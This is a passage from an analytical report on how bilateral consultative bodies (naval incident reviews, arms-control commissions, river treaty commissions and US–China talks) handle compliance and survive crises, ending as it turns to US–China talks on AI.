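FireEye had several other explanations. Xi was bringing hacking units under central control and punishing officials who used state resources for private purposes. Public exposure had forced at least one group to replace some of its tools. The charges against the five officers and the threat of sanctions had also made the consequences of being caught more serious. MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* reported that John Carlin, who had led the Justice Department's work on economic espionage,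 emphasised the charges. The dates fit his explanation and Xi's reforms about equally well. FireEye also noticed a further drop just before Xi's visit, possibly because Beijing wanted to avoid embarrassment. If so, Chinese leaders could restrain at least some of the hackers when they had a reason to.

The count may also exaggerate the decline. FireEye could see only what its customers and investigations revealed, and it thought the remaining hackers had become more focused and calculated. A group that learned to avoid detection would disappear from the count just as a group that had stopped would. Still, *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016), a Reuters report published by Fortune, cites private security executives and government advisers who said China appeared to be keeping its promise.

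After the promise, FireEye saw 13 groups break into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan. In several cases it did not see them take any data. In others the target was technology such as navigation software, which has both military and commercial uses. The promise covered only theft intended to give companies an advantage, so investigators needed to know what happened to the files afterwards to tell whether it had been broken. Disputes over copying AI models involve the same difficulty.

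In March 2018 the US Trade Representative found that China was still conducting and supporting theft from American companies' networks. This amounted to accusing China of breaking the 2015 agreement, but the report gave few specifics about the later incidents, according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration says China broke Obama-Xi hacking agreement*. James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told Inside Cybersecurity that most people thought the agreement was holding. An unnamed industry source told the publication that observable theft had decreased but not stopped.

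In August 2018 Michael Moss, a senior US intelligence official, testified that Chinese cyber activity was continuing at much lower volumes than before the 2015 agreement. Two months later the security company CrowdStrike called China the most prolific state hacker of the first half of 2018. Both statements can be true, because a large decline from a very high level can still leave a country ahead of its rivals. The US government never published official statistics, so nobody could measure how much commercial theft remained.

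### When shared data expose a cheat

The cod fishery comes close to a controlled comparison because the same two governments exchanged the same kind of data before and after Russian ships began unloading at sea. While the fish passed through Norwegian ports, Norway could check ships' reports against its own records. Once the fish went elsewhere, the exchange could no longer reveal the missing catch, however faithfully officials continued it. Cheating became harder again when port officials in other countries began keeping independent records. A captain can falsify a logbook, but it is much harder to make the false entries match the ship's satellite track, the transport ship's cargo and the weight of fish on the dock.

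Trade talks between the United States and China show what can happen when no such record exists. By the US Trade Representative's count, China promised at least eight times from 2010 to 2016 not to make foreign companies hand over technology in return for access to its market. Several of these promises came out of regular bilateral dialogues. The United States considered the problem as serious at the beginning of 2017 as before. Morrison explains that officials could pressure companies without writing anything down, and that companies were afraid to complain in public. The count is not neutral, because the United States was both making the accusation and judging it. Hacking, by contrast, left traces in victims' networks that private investigators could publish. It also brought criminal charges and a threat of sanctions, so better evidence was not the only difference between the two disputes.

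The wording of a promise affects how useful the evidence can be. A fishing quota is set in tonnes, so inspectors can compare it with the fish in a ship. To judge whether a country has kept a promise not to steal files for a certain purpose, an investigator has to follow the stolen files into that country's companies and ministries. Negotiators can partly avoid this problem by restricting acts that leave visible traces, even if those acts only roughly match the conduct they care about.

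It also matters who is hiding the conduct. Russian captains were cheating their own government, so the Russian government had some reason to want accurate figures. When a government's own agencies are responsible, its delegates may not know the truth, or may have orders to deny it. Regular meetings then give them a respectable place to repeat the denial, and may delay penalties while the other government waits for results from the talks.

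Even then, a forum can be useful to a government that brings its own evidence. Outside evidence can raise false alarms, as in the lake example, so the accused side should have a chance to offer an innocent explanation. The 2015 promise of timely answers was sensible for this reason. An American investigator who sent China the address of a server used in an attack, for example, could check whether the server went offline, whatever China said about who had been using it.

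## Do these forums hold up between military rivals?

The United States and the Soviet Union each had thousands of nuclear weapons when they set up two consultative bodies in 1972. One dealt with dangerous encounters between their navies, and the other with compliance with their first nuclear arms treaties. The United States and China set up a body for naval and air safety in 1998.

Both US–Soviet bodies served binding agreements, and each side could partly check the other's compliance independently. A ship's crew could photograph a bomber that flew too close, and a satellite could photograph a missile silo. The US–China body began with no comparable rules, so its members could discuss an encounter but had no bilateral standard for judging it.

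### Incidents at sea

By the late 1960s, Soviet and American crews often tried to intimidate each other. In May 1968 a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing its whole crew, after several close passes by the aircraft carrier USS Essex. *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012) also describes a collision two weeks earlier between Soviet warships and an American destroyer. The United States had proposed talks that spring, and the Soviet Union agreed to them in November 1970. Naval staff negotiated the text in only two nine-day sessions, according to the encyclopedia entry *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*. The two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972.

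The rules govern how crews behave and do not limit the size of either navy. A ship watching another must stay far enough away to avoid a collision. Crews may not simulate attacks on passing ships, launch objects towards them or shine lights on their bridges, and pilots may not perform aerobatics over them. Each navy normally gives three to five days' notice of anything that might endanger other ships or aircraft. According to a summary by FAS, an American arms control group, the navies exchange information on incidents through their attachés in each capital, and delegations meet every year to review how the agreement is working. The rules do not cover encounters between two submarines, at American insistence.

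The Soviet negotiators wanted to fix minimum distances, but the Americans refused, so the text uses general standards such as keeping "well clear". An article for the U.S. Naval Institute suggests that fixed distances may now make sense because crews can easily measure them with modern radar and satellite navigation. Without fixed distances, two captains can disagree in good faith about whether a pass broke the rules. Their navies can discuss such disagreements at the annual review.

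Before the first review, in Washington in May 1973, Vice Admiral J. P. Weinel told the American delegation not to posture or look for secrets, and to accept that the Russians might be right. The Soviet admiral's luggage had gone missing on the way, and when he asked Weinel where it was, Weinel replied, falsely, that the Americans had not finished searching it. The admiral spent the rest of the visit telling people how honest Weinel was. Winkler (2016), in *Trust Began with a Lie*, credits the meeting with a protocol that extended the ban on simulated attacks to merchant ships.

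Pedrozo, citing a retired American admiral, reports that incidents fell from 100 to 40 a year within two years of the agreement. The American withdrawal from Vietnam in 1973 may also have contributed. The Naval Institute article cites Winkler's view that the earlier incidents arose partly because the war had brought the fleets close together. If the withdrawal reduced encounters by 30%, and incidents in proportion, half the drop would have happened without the agreement.

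The Yom Kippur War of October 1973 was a harder test. Nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean to support opposite sides, but the two navies had no serious incidents.

### How the naval reviews survived

US-Soviet relations worsened sharply after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. The following April, the US Navy complained of repeated Soviet harassment of the USS Harlan County, a landing ship sent to watch an exercise in the Barents Sea. American officials considered postponing the annual review of the Incidents at Sea agreement, due in Moscow on 12 May. M. J. Cifrino, a Pentagon legal adviser, objected that the Soviets might treat a delay as a breach of the agreement, and that the review was the proper place to complain about violations. His argument prevailed, according to Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth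 Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*. The American delegates went to Moscow but declined the more lavish entertainment, while their hosts kept pointing out that the Soviet Navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner, and Soviet ships then obstructed American and Japanese recovery work. The United States protested through the agreement's procedure. The American fleet commander later recalled that the harassment stopped. At the 1984 review, a delegate found the Soviets eager to rebuild confidence.

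These are American recollections, but both sides made concessions. In 1983 the US Navy Secretary, John Lehman, said that American pilots had changed how they approached Soviet bombers after the Soviets raised concerns at a review.

The reviews had several advantages. They were run by naval officers, some of whom might have to apply the rules at sea, and the Hampton Roads Naval Museum (2018) considers this one reason the agreement succeeded. The officers could raise complaints with their counterparts with little publicity, so neither navy had to begin by defending itself in public. Both navies were also in danger, because a collision could kill sailors on both ships and either side could retaliate in kind for harassment. According to an American delegate quoted by Winkler, the Soviet Navy valued its direct relationship with the US Navy, which set it apart from the other Soviet services.

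Winkler's dissertation, *Cold War at sea*, concludes that contact between the navies changed their behaviour more than conventional diplomacy did. A review of his later book, published by Air University, argues that navies can cooperate because of political tension, not just despite it. The review's claim is plausible when both sides fear the same accident.

But the agreement did not settle who could sail where. In February 1988, two Soviet warships rammed two American ones in the Black Sea, where the Americans were testing Soviet claims to territorial waters. The governments addressed that dispute in a separate statement on how to interpret the law.

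Since Russia's intervention in Ukraine in 2014, Russian pilots have made several dangerously close passes, including one within 50 feet of an American patrol plane in November 2017. Rules meant to prevent accidents offer less protection when a government wants to frighten the other side. The U.S. and Russian navies have sometimes gone several years without an INCSEA review, but they met in July 2017 and again in May 2021, according to the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021).

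### Private questions about nuclear arms

The Standing Consultative Commission dealt with harder subjects, because a missile programme matters more to a government than an aircraft flying low over a destroyer. It served the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of May 1972, which restricted missile defences, and an interim agreement of the same month, which restricted launchers for long-range offensive missiles. Each side relied mainly on satellites and other remote sensors to check the other's compliance. The agreements prohibited both sides from interfering with these sensors or deliberately concealing weapons from them.

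When American or Soviet analysts saw something puzzling, their government could raise it in the commission, which met in Geneva at least twice a year. Each side sent a commissioner, a deputy and technical advisers. Their proceedings stayed private unless both commissioners agreed to publish them.

In the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979), the current and former US commissioners both thought that privacy made the exchanges more useful. Sidney Graybeal, the former commissioner, said that delegates could clear up an ambiguous activity before outsiders called it a violation, and without revealing how their government had learned of it. He wanted the Soviets to remain unsure what American intelligence could detect, because he believed the uncertainty deterred cheating.

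A State Department report printed with the hearing lists eight questions from the United States and six from the Soviet Union. One American question was a false alarm. In 1973 analysts noticed new silos at Soviet missile sites, which would have violated the interim agreement if they were meant for missiles. The Soviets said they were for launch control. After further discussions and more intelligence, the United States accepted this and closed the matter in 1977. In the terms of the lake example, the commission lowered the false-alarm rate, though this took years.

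In another case, in 1973 and 1974, the Americans saw signs that the Soviets were using an air defence radar to track ballistic missiles, possibly as a first step towards a banned defence system. When the United States raised the matter, the Soviets denied testing the radar for this purpose, but the activity stopped soon afterwards. The American delegates did not need an admission, because their own sensors could confirm the change.

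Sometimes a government admitted a fault. By early 1976 the Soviets were late in dismantling 41 old missile launchers, and they said so before the Americans could ask. They promised to finish by 1 June and not to begin sea trials of submarines with replacement launchers until then, and they kept both promises.

The United States also changed its conduct. It had been placing shelters of about 2,700 square feet over its Minuteman missile silos during construction work to protect them from the weather. The Soviets complained that the shelters blocked their satellites' view. The Americans cut the shelters' size by almost half in 1977 and stopped using them in 1979, during the SALT II treaty talks.

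The US-Soviet Standing Consultative Commission could not supply a rule that the SALT I negotiators had left out. In 1975 the United States complained about the size of a new Soviet missile, the SS-19. The United States had announced its own definition of a "heavy" missile in 1972, but the Soviets had never accepted it. The commission deferred the question, and the SALT II negotiators later agreed on a definition.

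The administration that reported this favourable record was asking the Senate to approve SALT II, so it had a reason to present Soviet compliance in a good light. Most of the remedies also required little sacrifice, since a government can switch off a test radar or shrink a shelter without giving up a weapon it badly wants.

### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The early-warning radar at Krasnoyarsk was too far inside the Soviet Union to be legal under the ABM Treaty, and the remedy was expensive. The United States raised the matter in the treaty's consultative commission in 1983. The Soviet delegates claimed that the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed. Podvig and Woolf (2019), in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*, report that the delegates eventually had to concede in the commission that the radar would be poorly suited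 to this. But the Soviet government continued to deny a violation.

Soviet planners chose the site of the Krasnoyarsk radar to save money. Michael Krepon's *Krasnoyarsk* (Arms Control Wonk, 2019) explains that a legal site in the far north would have meant building in brutal weather without supporting infrastructure. In December 1986, Soviet official Vitaly Katayev wrote in an internal note that the radar contradicted the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. George Washington University later published the note.

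Exchanging more information could do little to settle the dispute over the radar, because both governments knew where it stood and which way it faced. The question was whether the Soviet Union would tear down the 30-storey building.

Some officials in Washington also had reasons not to settle quietly. Podvig and Woolf note that the accusation helped the Reagan administration defend its own plan for a nationwide missile defence, which was incompatible with the treaty. Everard's *Arms Control Discourse* finds that the administration played down the commission between 1981 and 1985, while public accusations of Soviet cheating made useful talks harder. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol* reported considerable support within the administration for scrapping the commission. American delegates to the 1988 treaty review had instructions to record their position on the main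 disputes but not to negotiate, according to the U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988*.

A Soviet negotiator privately conceded that year that the radar was in the wrong place, as the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* records. The review still ended in deadlock. The United States then declared that new nuclear arms agreements would be "impossible" until the Soviets levelled the radar, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, wanted a treaty to reduce long-range missiles, and in September 1989 he agreed to dismantle the radar.

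A month later his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, publicly admitted the violation. He implied that the Soviet military had misled civilian leaders about the radar's purpose, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989). Demolition had begun by the following May, as The Washington Post reported in *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990).

The commission did not persuade the Soviet Union to give up the radar, but Podvig and Woolf think it helped both sides understand what the dispute was about. They contrast this with the dispute over the 9M729, a Russian cruise missile that led to the end of the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019. The United States raised its concerns with Russia in 2013, but that treaty's consultative commission did not formally meet on the issue until late 2016, and Washington did not publicly identify the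 missile until late 2017. Earlier meetings might have helped, but a more basic difference is that Gorbachev wanted arms control, while the later Russian government had doubts about the treaty.

A commission can also help two governments overlook a breach. In 2007 Russia tested a version of an existing missile with several warheads and declared it a new type. Under the START treaty of 1991, a new type was supposed to look different from the old one, but this missile did not. The treaty's commission agreed that Russia could mark the difference with a red-painted box on the missile's container. Podvig and Woolf infer that the United States had decided not to make an issue of it. The compromise avoided a quarrel, but it let Russia deploy hundreds of warheads it could not otherwise have deployed.

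### The United States and China at sea

China and the United States signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement in January 1998, and their officers meet under it in annual sessions and working groups. American officials had rejected calls to copy the 1972 agreement with the Soviet Union, and Pedrozo, who worked in the Pentagon during the negotiations, thinks they were right. He objects partly that such an agreement would treat the Chinese navy as an equal and raise its prestige. But this prestige helped give the Soviet Navy a reason to protect the 1972 agreement. Pedrozo's assessment of the Chinese navy is also dated, since China had no aircraft carriers in service when he was writing and now has three.

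His other objections are stronger. The United States considers surveillance lawful in another country's exclusive economic zone, which can extend 200 nautical miles from the coast. China regards American surveillance in its zone as a threat. Chinese civilian agencies were also responsible for most of the interference with American ships and aircraft from 2005 to 2009, and an agreement between navies would not have covered them. In March 2009, for example, two cargo ships directed by Chinese government vessels tried to snag the cable that the USNS Impeccable was towing, then stopped in its path and forced it to make an emergency stop.

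The forum's first major test came on 1 April 2001, when a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane about 70 miles off Hainan Island. The Chinese pilot was lost at sea. The damaged American plane landed on Hainan, and China held its crew for 11 days, until the US ambassador negotiated their release. The two sides discussed the collision at a special meeting of the forum in Guam in September and at a working group in Beijing in December. These meetings came too late to help the crew, but the two sides could use them to discuss how to avoid another collision.

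The US and Chinese militaries later added voluntary rules of behaviour for encounters at sea and in the air. They use the forum to review the previous year's incidents, according to Eurasia Review's *Time For A US-China Incidents At Sea Agreement?*. In *Behavioral Arms Control and East Asia*, Kühn and Williams (2024) recommend informal rules on behaviour because China may accept them more easily than limits on weapons. They warn, however, that other countries may see American standards of responsible conduct as serving American interests.

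China cancelled the forum's meetings in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. They resumed in April 2024. A working group met in Shanghai in April 2025, according to CGTN's *China, U.S. hold military maritime consultative agreement working group meeting* (2025). Reuters described it as the first working-level military meeting of President Trump's second term. After months of trade tensions, officers met again in Hawaii in November for a second working group meeting and the annual session. CGTN (2025) reported that they reviewed specific encounters and discussed how well both sides had followed the rules of behaviour.

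Another working group met in Honolulu on 28 and 29 May 2026. According to Dang (2026), this was the first military communication between the US and China since Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Beijing earlier that month. The US Coast Guard took part, but U.S. Indo-Pacific Command (2026) mentions only military representatives on the Chinese side, so the Chinese civilian agencies behind many earlier encounters may still be absent from the talks.

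Chinese and US officers agreed that effective communication could help frontline forces avoid miscalculation, according to The Standard's *Chinese US militaries hold candid talks on air and maritime safety*. That statement is too general to be much evidence that crews have become more careful. Still, the meetings have resumed and continued through serious disputes, and Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* uses the forum as a model for talks on AI.

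### Unanswered hotlines

The United States and China also have a hotline between their capitals and a Defense Telephone Link between their militaries. These have a poor record in emergencies, according to Elmgren and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*.

| Crisis | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1999: the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade | Calls on the hotline between the capitals went unanswered |
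| 2001: the collision near Hainan | Calls on the same hotline went unanswered |
| 2022: Pelosi's visit to Taiwan | China left the defence link dormant and cancelled several related military talks |
| 2023: a Chinese balloon crossed the United States | China left the defence link dormant |

Even in normal times, officials need to give 48 hours' notice to arrange a call on the defence link.

China probably stayed silent on purpose. It felt wronged in all four crises, and refusing to talk showed its anger and gave its leaders time to decide what to do. Better equipment would not prevent such silences, though a shorter notice period would help when both sides did want to talk.

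Four famous crises cannot show how often hotlines fail overall, because a call that clears up a minor misunderstanding may never become public. But governments install hotlines largely for major crises, so these failures count heavily against them.

### In a crisis and between crises

The hotline record and the 2022 cancellation support the claim that forums between rivals fail when governments most need them. If one government wants the talks more, the other can use them as a bargaining chip. Elmgren and Koh note that China has sought concessions for joining such arrangements before.

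The US–Soviet naval agreement is strong evidence that these forums can hold up between military rivals. Its complaint procedure worked in 1983, when relations were very bad, and its annual reviews continued, partly because both navies had something to lose if they stopped.

Another reply is that forums do most of their work between crises. The best evidence is the 1973 crisis in the Mediterranean, when commanders already had rules against simulating attacks and did not need to telephone the other side to learn them. Work done in quieter times can therefore make a crisis less dangerous even if one side does not answer the other's calls.

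Whether a forum holds up between military rivals depends on whether it produces something that crews can use on their own, such as rules, signals or advance notices. The US–China forum had existed for three years when US and Chinese military planes collided in 2001, but it had produced no such rules. Rules might not have prevented the collision, since China objected to the surveillance flight itself.

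It is hard to tell from the break in meetings from 2022 to 2024 whether regular talks make encounters safer, because relations between the two governments were poor during much of that time. Even if encounters became more dangerous, the hostility that stopped the meetings might also have made pilots more aggressive.

Whether a government keeps attending may also depend on what it can achieve there. Cifrino's argument for going to Moscow in 1980 was persuasive because the Americans had complaints and could raise them at the review. The Soviets also used the reviews to complain, as they did about the American approach to their bombers. China mainly objects to American surveillance ships and planes operating near its coast at all, and officers who meet to discuss safe distances have no authority to settle that.

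## Which conditions make such bodies last and matter?

Each case so far involved only two or three governments and many possible causes, so the cases can suggest conditions for success but can't show how often those conditions hold. Shared rivers provide a larger sample, because governments have signed hundreds of treaties about them. Researchers have recorded which ones set up a commission, require data exchange or include a way to settle disputes.

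### Do stronger river treaties prevent conflict?

Tir and Stinnett (2012), in *Weathering climate change*, studied countries that had signed at least one of 315 river agreements since 1950. They scored each agreement from 0 to 4, with one point each for monitoring, a procedure for resolving disputes, enforcement, and an international organisation to oversee it. They checked, for every year after two countries signed, whether the pair had begun a militarised dispute, in which one government threatens, displays or uses force against the other. This gave them 6,620 observations, one for each pair in each year.

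Pairs of countries whose treaties had more of these features began fewer militarised disputes, after accounting for trade, alliances, distance, relative power and how much fresh water the drier country had. The number of treaties a pair had signed made no detectable difference.

The size of the effect is less certain. Tir and Stinnett report that a treaty with all four features cuts the risk by 71%. But the coefficient in their main model is −0.173, so each feature multiplies the odds of a dispute by about 0.84. Four features would then cut the odds by about half, and the risk by no more than that.

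| Features in the treaty | Fall in risk that Tir and Stinnett report | Largest fall their coefficient allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 16% |
| 2 | 42% | 29% |
| 3 | 58% | 40% |
| 4 | 71% | 50% |

The second set of estimates, which lets the effect vary with water scarcity, puts the fall in the odds at 50% when water is at a middling level and 56% when it is severely scarce. About half is therefore a safer figure than 71%, but it is imprecise, since the margin of error on the coefficient allows for a fall of anywhere from 16% to 70%.

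Only 7% of the treaties had enforcement provisions, while 47% had monitoring and 35% had an international organisation. The result therefore mostly reflects softer features, which is encouraging for bodies that cannot compel anyone. However, the "dispute resolution" category covers everything from regular meetings to binding arbitration, and a single score cannot separate their effects. The militarised disputes also need not be about water. Tir and Stinnett argue that quarrels over a river can damage relations in general, but a commission could do useful work on pollution without affecting the risk of armed conflict.

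### Which features help, and where

In *The effectiveness of treaty design in addressing water disputes*, Mitchell and Zawahri (2015) examined treaty features separately, using diplomatic disagreements over cross-border rivers. Provisions for information exchange and for enforcement did most to keep these disagreements from becoming militarised, and both made negotiations more likely to succeed. Enforcement provisions also made governments more likely to comply with the agreements they reached, an advantage that a consultative body lacks.

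Their results for commissions were mixed. Countries that belonged to the same river basin organisation were more likely to reach agreement in peaceful talks, but they were also more likely to have militarised disputes and less willing to let a third party help. Perhaps governments tend to set up these organisations on rivers that are already disputed. Either way, the existence of a commission is a poor measure of success.

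More recent work emphasizes the functions that commissions perform. *The Effectiveness of Joint Basin Institutions in Managing International Water Disputes* (Zawahri, Schmeier and McCracken, 2025) compared bodies on the Euphrates and Tigris, the Mekong and the Indus, and concluded that data exchange, notification and conflict resolution all matter, but at different stages of a dispute. An analysis published by the International Water Law Project also stressed data exchange and notification, along with negotiation, and found that formal dispute procedures do not necessarily determine whether governments settle a dispute.

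Domestic administration matters too. *International agreement design and the moderating role of domestic bureaucratic quality* (Karreth and Tir, 2018) covers 11,197 yearly observations of pairs of countries that shared a river basin between 1984 and 2006. It uses a database of water-related events, from small military acts to major joint programmes, and a rating of how expert and politically independent each country's bureaucracy was, with each pair classed by its weaker bureaucracy.

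When both bureaucracies were strong, adding three treaty features raised the chance of at least one cooperative event in a year from 7% to 20%. When one was weak, even four features raised it only to 14%. In pairs of countries where one bureaucracy was weak, enforcement provisions were associated with less cooperation, possibly because governments became frustrated when a neighbour could not do what the treaty required. The measure counts new joint programmes as cooperative events, so a busy commission could improve a pair's record without improving the river.

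### Governments choose their partners

Friendly governments might sign stronger treaties and have fewer disputes even if the treaties had no effect. This is the same selection effect as before, but for whole agreements rather than single disputes.

Tir and Stinnett reply that, in earlier research, a history of conflict did not predict whether two countries would sign a river treaty or how many features it would have. Water scarcity did make treaties more likely, so the treaties may cover harder cases than average and so look less effective than they are. Karreth and Tir found only a weak correlation (0.09) between past cooperation and the number of treaty features. They also compared the same pair of countries before and after its treaty gained features, which removes the influence of any lasting friendship or hostility.

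That comparison cannot rule out the possibility that a temporary improvement in relations led two governments both to add a data clause and to stop quarrelling. Karreth and Tir tried to address this problem by using the number of countries in a river basin to predict how many features a treaty would have. The method works only if that number affects cooperation through treaties alone, but rivers shared by more countries may be harder to manage for many other reasons.

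These studies suggest that monitoring, data exchange and regular talks are of some use even without enforcement. They don't show how much a particular commission without enforcement would achieve, because none of them examines such bodies separately.

### Promised data and delivered data

A treaty may also promise data that nobody sends. IISD (2013) summarizes research on 287 river treaties signed between 1900 and 2007, which found that 37% provided for direct data exchange. Only 29% of the agreements that included data exchange required it to be regular.

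Mukuyu, Lautze and colleagues (2020), in *The Devil's in the Details*, asked 25 river organisations what data their members exchanged. Countries shared data on river flow in 76% of the basins, but they shared data on how much water their dams held in only 36%, and on how much they took from the river in 28%. Downstream countries most need their neighbours to share the data on storage and withdrawals, because they can measure flow at their own border but can't easily see what a neighbour stores or removes.

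In the sample studied by Mukuyu and colleagues, basins with written data protocols did not exchange flow data more often than those without. Eight basins without a protocol shared these data at least daily, compared with two that had one. Mukuyu and colleagues suggest that governments may write protocols where exchange is already difficult. The sample was small. It also consisted of organisations that had a working secretariat and reported on themselves, so data exchange is probably worse on the average river.

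Ansink, Gudmundsson and Houba reported in *Flow Variability and Data Sharing in Transboundary River Treaties* (July 2026) that treaties on rivers with more variable flow tend to have weaker data-sharing provisions. Their explanation is that better measurements cost money and can be less valuable to the parties when a river is more erratic. This pattern is unfortunate because a downstream country would find it hardest to tell a drought from a diversion on an erratic river.

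### The Indus commission

The Permanent Indus Commission consists of one commissioner from India and one from Pakistan. It oversees the Indus Waters Treaty of 1960, which gives India three eastern rivers and Pakistan most of the water of three western ones, on which India is upstream. The commission cannot force either government to act, but the treaty is binding, and disputes the commissioners cannot resolve can go to a neutral expert or a court of arbitration.

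The treaty survived three wars and long diplomatic freezes, according to Chatham House (2026). GIS Reports' *Hydropolitics and the weaponization of water* adds that the commissioners kept meeting during the wars of 1965 and 1971, which, if true, is remarkable for a forum between enemies.

The commission was in trouble well before 2025. It last met in May 2022, in New Delhi, and until then both countries had generally supplied the data they owed, according to ISSRA's *Implementing the Indus Water Treaty's Data-Exchange Regime*. Peoples' Review's *Escalating Indo-Pakistan water dispute* (2026) reports that, according to Pakistan's commissioner, India's monthly data have been missing since August 2023. Another Pakistani account, CISS's *The Indus Waters Treaty at a Crossroads*, connects India's refusal to meet with its objections to the arbitration forums.

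These accounts come from one side, but the dispute over arbitration is real. *The river in between* (Khan, 2026) reports that in 2022 the World Bank appointed both a neutral expert and the chair of a court of arbitration, while warning that running the two processes together posed practical and legal problems. India argues that this is illegal. The legal processes above the commission may therefore have helped to stop its work.

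On 23 April 2025, the day after an attack killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir, India put the treaty "in abeyance" until Pakistan credibly and permanently gave up support for cross-border terrorism. Pakistan denied involvement in the attack. The two countries fought from 7 to 10 May, according to ISAS (2026). India stopped its regular data exchange, halted the commission's inspection tours and flushed the reservoirs of two dams, according to Think Global Health.

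In January 2026 Pakistan's commissioner told an interviewer that India had raised and then lowered river flows three times since the announcement (Dawn, *India's 'abeyance' claim has no standing under treaty law*). By the end of June he had written to his Indian counterpart four times about changes in the Chenab River and received no answer. He did not claim that India had caused the changes, but said that without data Pakistan had to guess whether the cause was natural or an upstream dam. In the terms of the lake example, the chance of a false alarm has risen, which is dangerous because Pakistan has said it would treat an attempt to cut off its water as an act of war.

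India has not diverted the rivers on a large scale, mainly because it lacks the dams and canals to do so, according to Outlook India's *Can India Legally Exit Indus Waters Treaty?*. Vatsa (2026), in *India-Pakistan Water Row*, writes that large-scale storage or diversion is still years away. So Pakistan's continued supply of water is not evidence that the treaty is restraining India.

On 31 August 2026 the court of arbitration ruled that the treaty remained in force and that India could not suspend it alone. India rejected the ruling, so a binding treaty with no exit clause has not been enough to make India's commissioner resume meetings. Some notification did continue through the Indian High Commission, which sent Pakistan a flood alert about the River Tawi during the 2025 monsoon.

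### Two environmental bodies under strain

On 23 May 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on environmental protection. A joint committee met about once a year to oversee research on subjects such as air pollution, wildlife and earthquake prediction. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the committee did not meet again until 1985, although scientists continued some projects.

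The same governments continued their naval reviews through those years. One likely reason is that a delay in wildlife research, unlike a collision at sea, does people no immediate harm. Publicity may also have mattered, because a visit by a senior environmental official was a visible sign of friendship.

Finland and the Soviet Union created a joint commission on their border waters in 1964. One of its main concerns is the River Vuoksi, which drains Finland's Lake Saimaa into Russia. When the lake is dangerously high, Finland wants to release more water, which can cost Russian hydropower stations money. A rule agreed in 1989 lets Finland change the flow to prevent floods or very low water, and provides for compensation if this causes losses downstream.

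Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 cut off much of the official contact between Finland and Russia. It is unclear how much of the commission's wider work has survived. But dam operators can follow the Vuoksi rule without a meeting, just as naval crews could follow the Incidents at Sea rules without one.

### Conditions with good support

Of these conditions, having capable domestic agencies has the best statistical evidence. Karreth and Tir's finding held up in many alternative tests, and their examples show why it is plausible. Israel could meet its promise to supply water to Jordan partly because Israeli officials raised prices, set allocations and monitored consumption. In the Barents Sea, port inspectors could turn away undocumented cod. But capable agencies are not enough, since Norway had them and still missed its target for nitrogen oxides. They also affect what a body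 achieves more than how long it lasts. India and Pakistan kept their commission going for decades with bureaucracies that Karreth and Tir rate as below average.

There is also good evidence that independent data help these bodies, though it comes mainly from individual cases. The statistical studies measure whether a treaty provides for information exchange, not whether either side can check what it receives. Norway's trouble with hidden cod landings and the satellite evidence behind the US–Soviet nuclear talks both suggest that checking is crucial. Independent data also matter because a government can stop sending its own at any time, as the Indus case shows.

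There is good evidence that mutual exposure to harm gives governments a reason to restrain themselves and to protect a forum in a crisis. Tir and Stinnett estimate that an upstream–downstream relationship raises the risk of a militarised dispute by 91%, compared with 40% for a change from abundant water to severe scarcity. The contrast between the two US–Soviet bodies of 1972 is also consistent with this. However, a body can last a long time without mutual exposure, as the Indus commission did.

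### Conditions that are only plausible

Disputes over other issues can clearly stop a forum, as those over terrorism, Afghanistan and Taiwan did. Even friendly countries are vulnerable. New Security Beat (2026) cites the US decision to suspend talks with Canada on the Columbia River Treaty as an example of governments putting short-term national aims ahead of water cooperation. There is much less evidence that designers can protect a forum from such disputes in advance. GIS Reports credits the Indus treaty's robust framework with shielding the commissioners during wars, but the same framework did not shield them in 2025. Perhaps earlier Indian governments chose not to use the river as leverage. Keeping publicity low and using officials below ministerial rank may help, as they seem to have done for the navies.

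Fixed meetings are useful mainly because a government that wants to skip one has to refuse openly, which helped save the 1980 naval review. But the Indus commissioners have not met for more than four years, although their treaty requires them to meet at least once a year. None of the large studies isolates the effect of a meeting schedule.

Technical counterparts may keep small disagreements away from politicians. Tir and Stinnett cite the Komati River in southern Africa, where observers attributed successful cooperation to technical experts handling most issues. American and Soviet scientists also kept working together after their committee stopped meeting. But cooperation between experts may survive a political rupture because their work threatens nobody. The Indus commissioners, who are normally senior engineers, could not overrule a cabinet.

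The evidence on narrow scope is the most mixed. The Incidents at Sea reviews had a narrow subject and survived, and the International Joint Commission lost favour after it took on a wider role as a watchdog. But the Indus commission also had a narrow subject, while the broad US–Soviet environmental programme could drop some projects and keep others. Narrowness can also make a body less useful. India and Bangladesh share 54 rivers but exchange data on only some of them, mostly in the monsoon (Adhikary et al., *Rethinking cooperation*). Bangladesh has asked for year-round data, and India has been cautious about agreeing.

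## What have the United States and China tried on AI so far?

By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to open a channel for AI incidents, but neither had announced that the channel was working. Their officials had held two rounds of talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024 and in New York in September 2026.

### Geneva, May 2024

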